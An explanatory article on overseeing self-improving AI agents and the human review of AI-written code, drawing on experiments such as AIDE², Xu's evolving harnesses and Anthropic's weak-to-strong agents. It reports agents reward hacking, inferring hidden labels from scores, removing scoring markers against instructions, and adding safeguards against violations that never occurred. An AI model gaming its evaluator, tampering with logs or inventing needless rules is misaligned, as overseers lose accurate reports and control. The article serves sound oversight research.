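In AIDE², a system from Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then tries to improve programs for AI research tasks on a fixed budget. The inner agent sees a public score as it works, but the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises a private grade, based on data the inner agent never sees. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days without human intervention, and the system accepted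 seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

The private grade made a difference. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score. The other two runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the best-known run was also the most productive. Weco then tested its final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

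| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent convincingly outperforms the original agent on the first three tests, but it clearly outperforms the engineers' agent only on the programming contests. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent is within the noise. The weather result comes from one task that each agent attempted three times.

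Weco also measured reward hacking, which means raising a proxy score without getting closer to the real aim. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimise code. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and saw only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train real models. They counted a program as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, either crashed or lost over half of that speedup.

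The hack rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the engineers' agent. *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that Weco's July announcement had given a fall from 63% to 34%. With 38 test cases, 55% and 32% correspond to 21 and 12 hacks, and only three cases separate the final agent from the engineers' one. The definition of a hack also includes honest attempts that failed in training. The result is encouraging, but weak evidence that self-improvement makes agents more honest.

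Inspection showed that the final agent explored several approaches at once, whereas the original had kept refining its best solution. The final agent also gave the model a short summary of earlier work instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. A new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on past runs, it never changed a choice. Someone reading the diff could easily have counted the rule as a safeguard. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the final agent drive its performance and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites.

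### Keeping whatever runs, or whatever does no harm

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used a much weaker gate. The experiment began with a 49-line harness. In each of five rounds, a model used its current harness to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then read the complete records and rewrote the harness. It could edit any file in the harness, but not the graders or the small interface that called the model, ran commands and recorded everything. A new version replaced the old one, without any comparison of their scores, if it ran without crashing, changed only the harness, and stayed within a limit on added lines.

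Even so, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points on held-out tasks. Each scored about as well as it did with the engineer-built harness people commonly use with it, Claude Code for GLM-5.3 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Many of the gains came from basic repairs. On one benchmark not used in these rounds, the original harness often failed because search results were too long for the model to read. The evolved harness shortened them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34 to 90.

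Luna's decline shows how errors can build up over several rounds. In the first round, the model added a routine that deleted old messages when a conversation grew too long. This removed information it needed, so its runs took longer. Luna mistook the extra steps for pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. In tasks that involved talking to users, the routine deleted the users' requests. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. The gate accepted all of these versions because they ran. Comparing old and new scores on tasks that involved users would probably have caught the problem.

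GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, made a similar mistake in a later stage. It added a rule that made one category of tasks in the GAIA2 benchmark impossible to complete, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. The model had just reviewed 20 older tasks, a step meant to prevent such damage, but none of them belonged to that category.

Agents may also add safeguards against problems that never occurred. For *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple board game in which a program could determine with certainty whether a move was illegal. They showed five models records of entirely legal games and let them choose which safeguards to add, including one against a kind of violation that never occurred. The models chose that safeguard in none of 60 runs when the games had no noticeable pattern, but in 15 of 60 when some games happened to repeat a square. In those 15 runs,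 they cited violations that had not happened. One model accounted for 11 of the 15.

The useless safeguard stopped appearing when the prompt no longer implied that the games contained failures, and also when the models were told that the list of rules was complete. But when the models added safeguards over several rounds, it returned even with neutral instructions. By the fourth round, it had entered 11 of 60 runs under a rule that accepted any change that didn't lower the score. Under a rule that required a higher score, it entered 2 of 60 runs, both times in a change that also included useful safeguards.

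A third rule accepted a safeguard only if the model cited a real failure that the safeguard would prevent. This rule excluded the useless safeguard from all 60 runs and admitted the useful ones every time. The experiment used one game and a menu of four options, so its rates are weak evidence about other software. But an overseer can apply the third rule without reading the code, by opening the log that the agent cites and checking that the failure is there. This check is harder when nobody has defined exactly what counts as a failure.

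### Where the evaluator's boundary leaks

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which nine Claude agents worked on an open research problem. They did not rewrite themselves, but they did the kind of research that could change how developers train later models. The task was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

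$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that didn't contain the correct labels. A separate server scored the agents' predictions, and the researchers stored important logs outside the sandboxes so that agents could not delete them by accident.

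The agents still found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They selected lucky random starting points, found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, and inferred some of the hidden labels from the scores they received. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. An overseer therefore has to control what agents can learn from their scores as well as who can open the answer file.

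Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so 97% is probably too high an estimate of how the methods would do on new data. They tried two of the methods on other datasets; one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. This doesn't show that the agents' methods cannot transfer, because they tried only one way of drawing out the model's own judgments and suspect that it didn't do so well enough. Anthropic adds that people chose both the problem and the way to score it.

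AIDE² had a different kind of leak. The hidden scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case crash if any one failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it. But code the agent wrote could still affect the agent's hidden grade, and some of the increase in that grade may have come from the repair.

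Sakana AI, a company that worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported a less benign case from a separate trial of the system. The trial aimed to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the scoring relied on, despite instructions not to. The record of code changes made this easy to find. The agent should not control the logs that the evaluator reads, because that would make the evaluator less independent.

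### From a better agent to a better improver

For self-improvement to keep accelerating, each new agent would have to be better at making further improvements. AIDE²'s main run doesn't test this, because the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites. Weco tested it separately by having an agent from the middle of the run propose them instead. Three runs with this agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the engineers' agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

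The Darwin Gödel Machine offers somewhat better evidence, because its agents made more progress when they modified themselves than when the original agent did all the modifying. But its score measures how well agents fix bugs in other software. Zhang and colleagues assume that this reflects how well the agents can improve themselves.

University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) observes that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything a fixed benchmark can detect. If an agent's scores level off, it may therefore have reached the limit of the test rather than its own. A changing evaluator could reveal further progress, but an overseer would then have to judge the evaluators too.

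The experiments used tasks that a program can score within hours, so they show little about goals such as honesty or good research judgment, or about harm that takes months to appear. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and Xu's experiment, the model's weights never changed, so a loop that also trains its own model could behave very differently. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour in their agents, but those agents used a 2024 model in a tightly confined setting. Their finding is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, particularly when those models have access to a company's real systems.

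### What an agent should not control

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox. This follows from the principle of least privilege, which is to give each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. A proposer needs to read its past runs and edit a copy of its harness, but not to install that copy. The candidate needs access to its test tasks but not to the answers. The program that installs accepted versions should accept commands only from the gate or a person.

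Permissions that exist only as instructions in the harness are weak, because the agent may rewrite them. In Xu's experiment, the safeguards were in parts the agent could not edit, including the interface, the sandboxes and the limits on network access. A sandboxed agent may still affect other systems through the connections the sandbox permits, so an overseer needs to know every connection and what can pass through it.

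Versioning means keeping every earlier state of the system and a record of which state each one came from. To be usable for rollback, a saved state has to include the prompts, notes, permissions, package versions and exact model as well as the code. Xu's agents, for example, left notes for later rounds about what had worked. If an overseer had restored Luna's original harness but kept its notes, the model might well have made the same mistake again.

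People still have to correct the evaluator sometimes, as the faulty scoring script in AIDE² shows. They should make these corrections separately from the agent's changes and then rerun the earlier versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a score rose because the agent improved or because the evaluator changed.

### One change from proposal to release

Consider an agent that wants to reduce its costs by deleting old messages from long conversations, as Luna did. In a well-designed system, a person can examine and stop the change at several points:

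| Point | What a person can see | What a person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The diff, the failure it cites, and the log of that failure | A change with no real failure behind it, or one that needs new permissions |
| Build | The approved source, the tools used, and the finished program | A program that doesn't match the source |
| Sandbox trial | Commands, files opened, connections attempted | The trial itself, without affecting other work |
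| Gate | Old and new results on held-out tasks, by task type | A change that helps on average but ruins one kind of task |
| Limited release | Costs, timeouts and complaints on a small share of real work | The new version, by sending its work back to the old one |
| Full release | The version in use and everything derived from it | Further use of that version and its descendants |

A reviewer reading the proposal would see a few lines that delete messages. To recognise the danger, the reviewer has to know that those messages include users' requests, which the diff may not show. The sandbox trial would look normal because deleting old messages breaks no rule.

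The gate could still accept the change if most of its tasks involved no users, and the average score might even rise. The overseer therefore needs separate results for tasks with users and a count of timeouts. The limited release also has to include tasks with users, because a release that started with overnight maintenance jobs, for example, would not reveal the fault.

If the fault appears only after full release, the agent may already have made further changes that depend on it. In Luna's case, rolling back only the latest version would have left the deletion routine in place, because it dated from the first round. The overseer would have to go back to the version before the first deletion, then decide which later changes are worth retesting.

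### Checking the tools that build the program

A reviewer reads source code, but the computer usually runs a program that tools have built from it. These tools include the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and build scripts and packages written by other people. If someone has tampered with one of them, the program can do things that appear nowhere in the source the reviewer approved.

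In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained that a compromised compiler can pass hidden behaviour on to its successors, even if their source code is clean. This can happen because developers often build a new version of a compiler with the old one. A self-modifying agent has a similar problem if its flawed gate approves the next gate.

Reproducible builds can reveal some tampering. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Developers have to remove harmless differences, such as the recorded time of the build. Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If one machine has added something, its file will differ. But if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, the files will all be compromised and still match.

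In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a way to check the compiler itself, called diverse double-compiling. Let $A$ be the compiler program under suspicion, $s$ its source code, and $T$ a second compiler from an independent source. The check has three steps:

1. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result is a new compiler, $X$.
2. Compile $s$ with $X$. The result is $Y$.
3. Compare $Y$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$X$ will usually differ from $A$, because $T$ translates code in its own way. But if $A$ is a faithful translation of $s$, the two should behave identically and produce the same file when they compile $s$. If developers built $A$ by having it compile $s$, that file is $A$ itself, so $Y$ should match $A$ exactly.

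A match shows that $A$ does what its source code specifies, provided that $T$ translated the source correctly and the build is reproducible. $T$ may have other faults, as long as they don't affect this one compilation. A mismatch needs explaining, though the cause may be a harmless difference in settings. The check can't reveal harmful code in $s$, but people can look for it by reading $s$. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

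An agent's harness is often written in Python, which is run by a program called an interpreter rather than compiled in advance. The overseer still has to know where the interpreter and packages came from, and should treat an agent's request to change them as a request to change the trusted base. If an agent could edit its build scripts without separate approval, reviewing its other code would be much less useful.

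None of this works as well for a model's weights. Large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice, and no readable source describes how the finished model should behave. An overseer can check whether anyone has swapped or altered the weights since testing by comparing the file in use with the file that passed the tests. To find out whether training put something unwanted into the weights, the overseer has to examine the model itself.

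## Controlled experiments on people who check AI work

Experimenters can test a human reviewer much as they would test an automatic gate, by supplying material with known faults and counting how many get through. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did this with postconditions, which people would have to read instead if they stopped reading code. They gave a series of short functions to 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with a description of what it should do and a postcondition written by a language model. The programmers had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition was too.

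The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right output. A correct postcondition could still be weak, so the programmers also rated how completely it described the function.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They were a little better at judging completeness, as their ratings rose slightly with the number of bugs each postcondition could catch (correlation 0.18).

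If an agent writes 100 postconditions and 20 of them are wrong, reviewers with these success rates would accept 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted postconditions would be wrong, compared with 20% without review. The reviewers would also reject 21 correct ones.

### Two faults in one assertion

One of the functions takes a list of numbers and a limit, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the limit. Kaufman and Murali use it to show how a plausible postcondition can go wrong. With the variables renamed, the postcondition is:

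```python
assert (not result) or any(
    abs(a - b) < limit
    for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion passes if either of its two parts holds. The first part, `not result`, holds whenever the function returns False. The second holds if the list contains two numbers that meet the conditions in the brackets. Readers may want to look for the assertion's two faults before reading on.

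First, the assertion checks nothing when the function returns False, so a broken function that always returned False would pass. This makes the postcondition incomplete, but not incorrect in the experiment's sense.

The second fault is in `a != b`. This condition should stop the program from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values rather than positions, so it also skips two equal numbers in different places. Take the list [1, 5, 5] and a limit of 1. The function rightly returns True, because the two 5s are zero apart. The assertion ignores that pair and considers only 1 and 5, which are 4 apart, so it rejects a right answer. A better version would compare positions and require the function to return True exactly when it finds a close pair:

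```python
assert result == any(
    abs(numbers[i] - numbers[k]) < limit
    for i in range(len(numbers)) for k in range(i))
```

Only 18% of the programmers who saw the incorrect postcondition for this function recognised that it was wrong. For a function that lists the elements two lists share, 10% did. But for a function about matching parentheses, 82% did, and only 18% of those who saw the correct postcondition accepted it. These percentages are rough, since each is based on about 14 answers on average, but they suggest that people were not simply approving whatever they saw.

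### Why people missed the faults

Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The functions were short and needed no specialist background, and Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions made people more accurate.

Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or they may have spent it confirming a fault they already suspected.

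A follow-up study supports the second explanation. Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning about five functions each, giving 50 responses. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition to be wrong, they worked through a counterexample. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a suspicion. They only occasionally looked for counterexamples to postconditions that seemed right.

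People judged postconditions well when they could compare them with the description one requirement at a time. One participant, for example, noticed that a postcondition never required the inputs to be whole numbers. This method doesn't expose the second fault in the close-numbers assertion, because each phrase of the description seems to have a counterpart in the code. In the main experiment, people were also better at judging assertions that contained type checks or arithmetic equations.

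Participants got 11 of the 50 responses wrong, an accuracy of 78%. Seven of those errors were among the 12 responses in which they relied on intuition. People in the main experiment were right a little over half the time on the same five functions. Having to explain themselves may have made the second group more careful, but they were also different people, and all of them had accurate comments to help them.

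A program could do the searching that most people skipped. It could run the close-numbers assertion on thousands of short lists, using a simple, trusted version of the function to supply the right outputs. Any list with a repeated number and no other close pair would reveal the second fault and give the reviewer a concrete example to judge.

### Explanations that leave something out

Most of the postconditions came with a comment in plain English. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, some were stricter, some were looser, and some were stricter in some ways and looser in others. If a postcondition required a sorted list without repeats, a looser comment might mention only the sorting.

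Kaufman and Murali predicted in a registered plan that comments would help, but they found that comments did not improve people's judgments overall, even when the comments matched exactly. People took 11 to 20 seconds longer when there was a comment, so they probably read it.

The looser comments seem to have done harm. People who saw them were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people with no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). Their accuracy was significantly lower, in the statistical sense, only when compared with that of people who saw exact comments, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so this is modest evidence. It still matters for overseers because an agent's summary of its own change has to leave things out, and so is nearly always looser than the change itself.

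The postconditions and comments came from older models, mainly GPT-3.5. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### What an AI review draws attention to

Reviewers can also get help from an AI that lists the problems in a change. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Its training data included code with bugs that people had inserted. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

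Such help may also narrow what people look at. Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help, started from a review by ChatGPT, or started from a review that named every planted problem and that they believed to be automatic. When they started from either review, they looked mostly at the places it mentioned.

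Focusing on the parts of the code that an AI review flags is useful when the review is complete. When it isn't, people may overlook problems elsewhere, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls the effect counterproductive. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers with AI reviews found a larger number of minor problems, but they didn't find a larger number of serious ones or save any time. The main limit here was where people directed their attention.

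Some invented numbers show what the effect depends on. Suppose reviewers find half of all faults on their own. With an AI review, they find 90% of the faults it names but only 20% of the others. If the AI names a share $c$ of the faults, the reviewers find

$$0.9c + 0.2(1-c),$$

which is more than half only if $c$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A good AI reviewer would easily pass this mark on common bugs. It might not on faults that depend on specialist knowledge. In small tests by Zietsman (2026), four AI reviewers missed a planted violation of a medical coding rule every time.

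An overseer could write down their own concerns before opening the AI's review. That should keep the review from determining where they look first, although Tufano and colleagues did not test this order.

AI reviewers working alone can err in the opposite direction from the programmers who judged postconditions. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), the AI reviewers accepted about 1% of buggy programs. But when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 16% of the correct programs. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, about 10 rejections would be justified and 14 would be false alarms. Somebody still has to tell them apart, which may require as much understanding as an ordinary review.

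### Code that people believe an AI wrote

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful when they are told that an AI wrote the code. In the experiment, 32 software practitioners each reviewed four Python files while a device tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Some participants saw these passages with the label, and others saw the same passages without it.

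Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The eye movements between these pauses were about as long as on unlabelled code. Short movements are a sign of detailed reading, so participants apparently spent more time without reading more thoroughly. Most also said that they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of these faults participants found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped. The labels also gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against.

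Labels about who wrote code can also change which code people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals compared pairs of fixes that language models had written for real security flaws. After each choice, the experimenters falsely said that a person had written one of the two fixes, and let the participant choose again. Participants showed signs of switching towards the "human" fix, and some admitted to this bias, but most ignored the authorship information.

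Both fixes in each pair compiled and passed the relevant tests, so the experiment measured which fixes people preferred, not whether they could spot a bad one. Participants favoured fixes that kept the program's existing functions, looked easy to install and made clear how they removed the flaw. An agent that learned from such choices could get more approvals by making its fixes look clear and easy to install, even if they were no safer.

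### One adviser or two opponents

Some changes are too unfamiliar for an overseer to judge directly, even with time to study them. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on people who were not experts in the ten scientific and technical topics covered, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds.

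Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the false statement about half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The evidence for debate is weaker than it looks from these figures. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If that was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened anyway when people answered again. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, and the percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But another group, which read the debates before discussing them, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

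The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A team of overseers might therefore benefit from recording individual verdicts before anyone discusses them.

Weighting judgments by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were more often right after a debate. Among the most confident 28% of judgments, 75% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Confidence did not predict accuracy for the programmers who judged postconditions, so a company would have to test whether it does for its own reviewers.

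### When the adviser is usually right

Testing people with an adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time is convenient, but a useful AI system is right much more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more realistic case of open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. They chose difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

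In the first study, 192 people answered questions before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half also read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but on questions the model got wrong, those who had read both sides were more accurate.

The second study gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of questions to research, which the model had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%.

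Doing their own research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people's confidence rose whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking them one by one may make its conclusion seem more credible. This could also happen in code review if an agent accurately describes nine harmless edits and misjudges the tenth.

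A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

Beating the model is hard for a simple mathematical reason. Let $q$ be the share of questions it gets right, $a$ the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. When there are only two possible answers, the person's accuracy is $qa + (1-q)b$. This is higher than $q$ only if

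$$\frac{b}{1-a} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

To improve on the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19. A reviewer who improves on one model's answers may therefore make a more accurate model's answers worse. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rejected 49% of incorrect postconditions and 26% of correct ones, a ratio of about 1.9.

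This calculation weights both kinds of mistake equally. A reviewer who often rejects good changes can still be worth having if they stop a few very dangerous ones.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to, partly because they used different baselines. Carro and colleagues measured whether people improved on their own first answers. Recchia and colleagues compared aids in a setting where people could have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the adviser. A final score of 57.6% was an improvement in the first setting but would have been a failure in the second. Debate also gave people the opposing case, while the list of research questions left them to find it. Both sets of results are consistent with the finding that people who saw arguments for both sides did better when the model was wrong.

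Lack of knowledge was an important limit in both. Extra time did not make up for it, and in the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' study, few people went beyond 20 minutes even though they were allowed to and would earn $15 for each correct answer. The list of research questions was also poor, as experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, part of that success probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and their own company's system may be one of the last subjects on which they do.

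### Showing the shape of a change

An ordinary diff can fail to show how a change affected the whole system. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps a program's main parts and their connections. After an agent's edit, the map marks what the agent added, modified or removed, and developers can zoom in from the whole system to individual components. Twelve developers used the tool for a week on their own projects.

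One developer asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. The map marked one removal, and the developer realised that the agent had deleted an audio warning. Another asked an agent to split a web application into modules. The map showed no new modules, which made the developer suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

Someone who read all of an ordinary diff could have seen both problems, but the map made them easier to notice. This suggests that the way the material was presented had been part of the difficulty. People need different maps for different questions, however. One developer working on a physics simulation found the map too coarse to trace how a change to one component would affect later calculations.

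Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident in their understanding of their systems, while only two said they trusted the agent more. That is a good result if their understanding really improved. Sahni and colleagues did not plant faults or include a comparison group, so nobody knows which problems the developers missed. The map also leaves out minor parts to stay readable, so, like a loose comment on a postcondition, it could raise confidence while omitting important details.

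Splitting a large change into smaller ones is a simpler way to improve its form. Marco di Biase and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 28 developers. The developers raised fewer false alarms when the changes were split, but they did not find more of the real defects.

### Experts on their own systems

These experiments probably underestimate experts who have worked on a system for years, because a single function or a 77-line file gives them little chance to use what they know about it. They might see at once the danger in a change like GPT-5.6 Luna's deletion of old messages. Programming experience did not help with postconditions, but that finding is little evidence about the value of knowing a particular system.

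Familiarity with the code also affects what help people want. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two AI review tools on real work. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preferences do not show which tool helped them catch more faults.

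In other respects the experiments may overstate how well reviewers do. About half of the postconditions were wrong, and the programmers had only ten to judge. At work, reviewers may see hundreds of sound changes between one serious fault and the next. People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in images like those from baggage scanners missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same applies to code, a short test would overestimate how well a reviewer catches faults after a month of clean changes.

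Volunteers also don't have deadlines, colleagues waiting for approval, or responsibility for the consequences. Some of these pressures make people more careful and others make them hurry. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' fatigue, their tendency to trust automation, and their skills.

A company could collect some of this evidence by planting faults among the changes its own engineers review. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. The company would need to record every planted fault and have a reliable way to remove each one before release. It could then measure how often people who understand the system miss a fault, and compare reviews done with and without an AI's comments.

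## Observation: how developers and AI companies oversee code today

AI companies publish a good deal about how much code their models write, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none has published a measure of how well its staff understand that code. The evidence on everyday oversight is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from company statistics, the public records of open-source projects, and developers' accounts of their own habits.

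### What the companies count

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for code written by Claude counts only lines merged, or accepted, into the shared codebase. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

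The amount of new code by itself affects oversight. Someone who spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, but gives no figures for how long engineers spend on it or how much code nobody reads.

An automatic Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic ran it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so this is good evidence that the reviewer catches bugs that those checks miss. The test can't show whether the AI reviews code better than people do, because the sample leaves out bugs that people caught, some of which the AI might have missed. It also leaves out false alarms and bugs that never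 caused an incident.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. But engineers don't correct mistakes they haven't noticed, so the success rate could rise because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people look less closely. The judge may spot some mistakes that the engineer missed.

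OpenAI publishes similar figures, including how often people intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing to a published measure of understanding, but a poor one. A person may intervene after reading the code, or because the program crashed.

Other figures concern how much of the work people still direct. Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 as led by Claude, and over 90% as work in which AI at least "collaborates". According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's figures cover all research and development while DeepMind's covers code changes, so they can't be compared directly. A person can also steer or supervise an agent without opening the files it changes.

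Some employees describe the change more bluntly. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage where development is automated and people step in only for exceptions. A few remarks by prominent employees can't show how common this is, but they make it unsafe to assume that someone has read the code an AI company merges.

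### What review records show

Open-source projects publicly record who reviewed each change and what they wrote. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge or reject, and counted the comments on particular lines by people other than the author.

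The researchers sorted the changes by whether they carried traces of AI, such as a note crediting Claude Code. They separately treated 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, and the table leaves these accounts out. The table's figures for average length and comments per change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| Merged changes | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
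|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 603 lines | 772 lines |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

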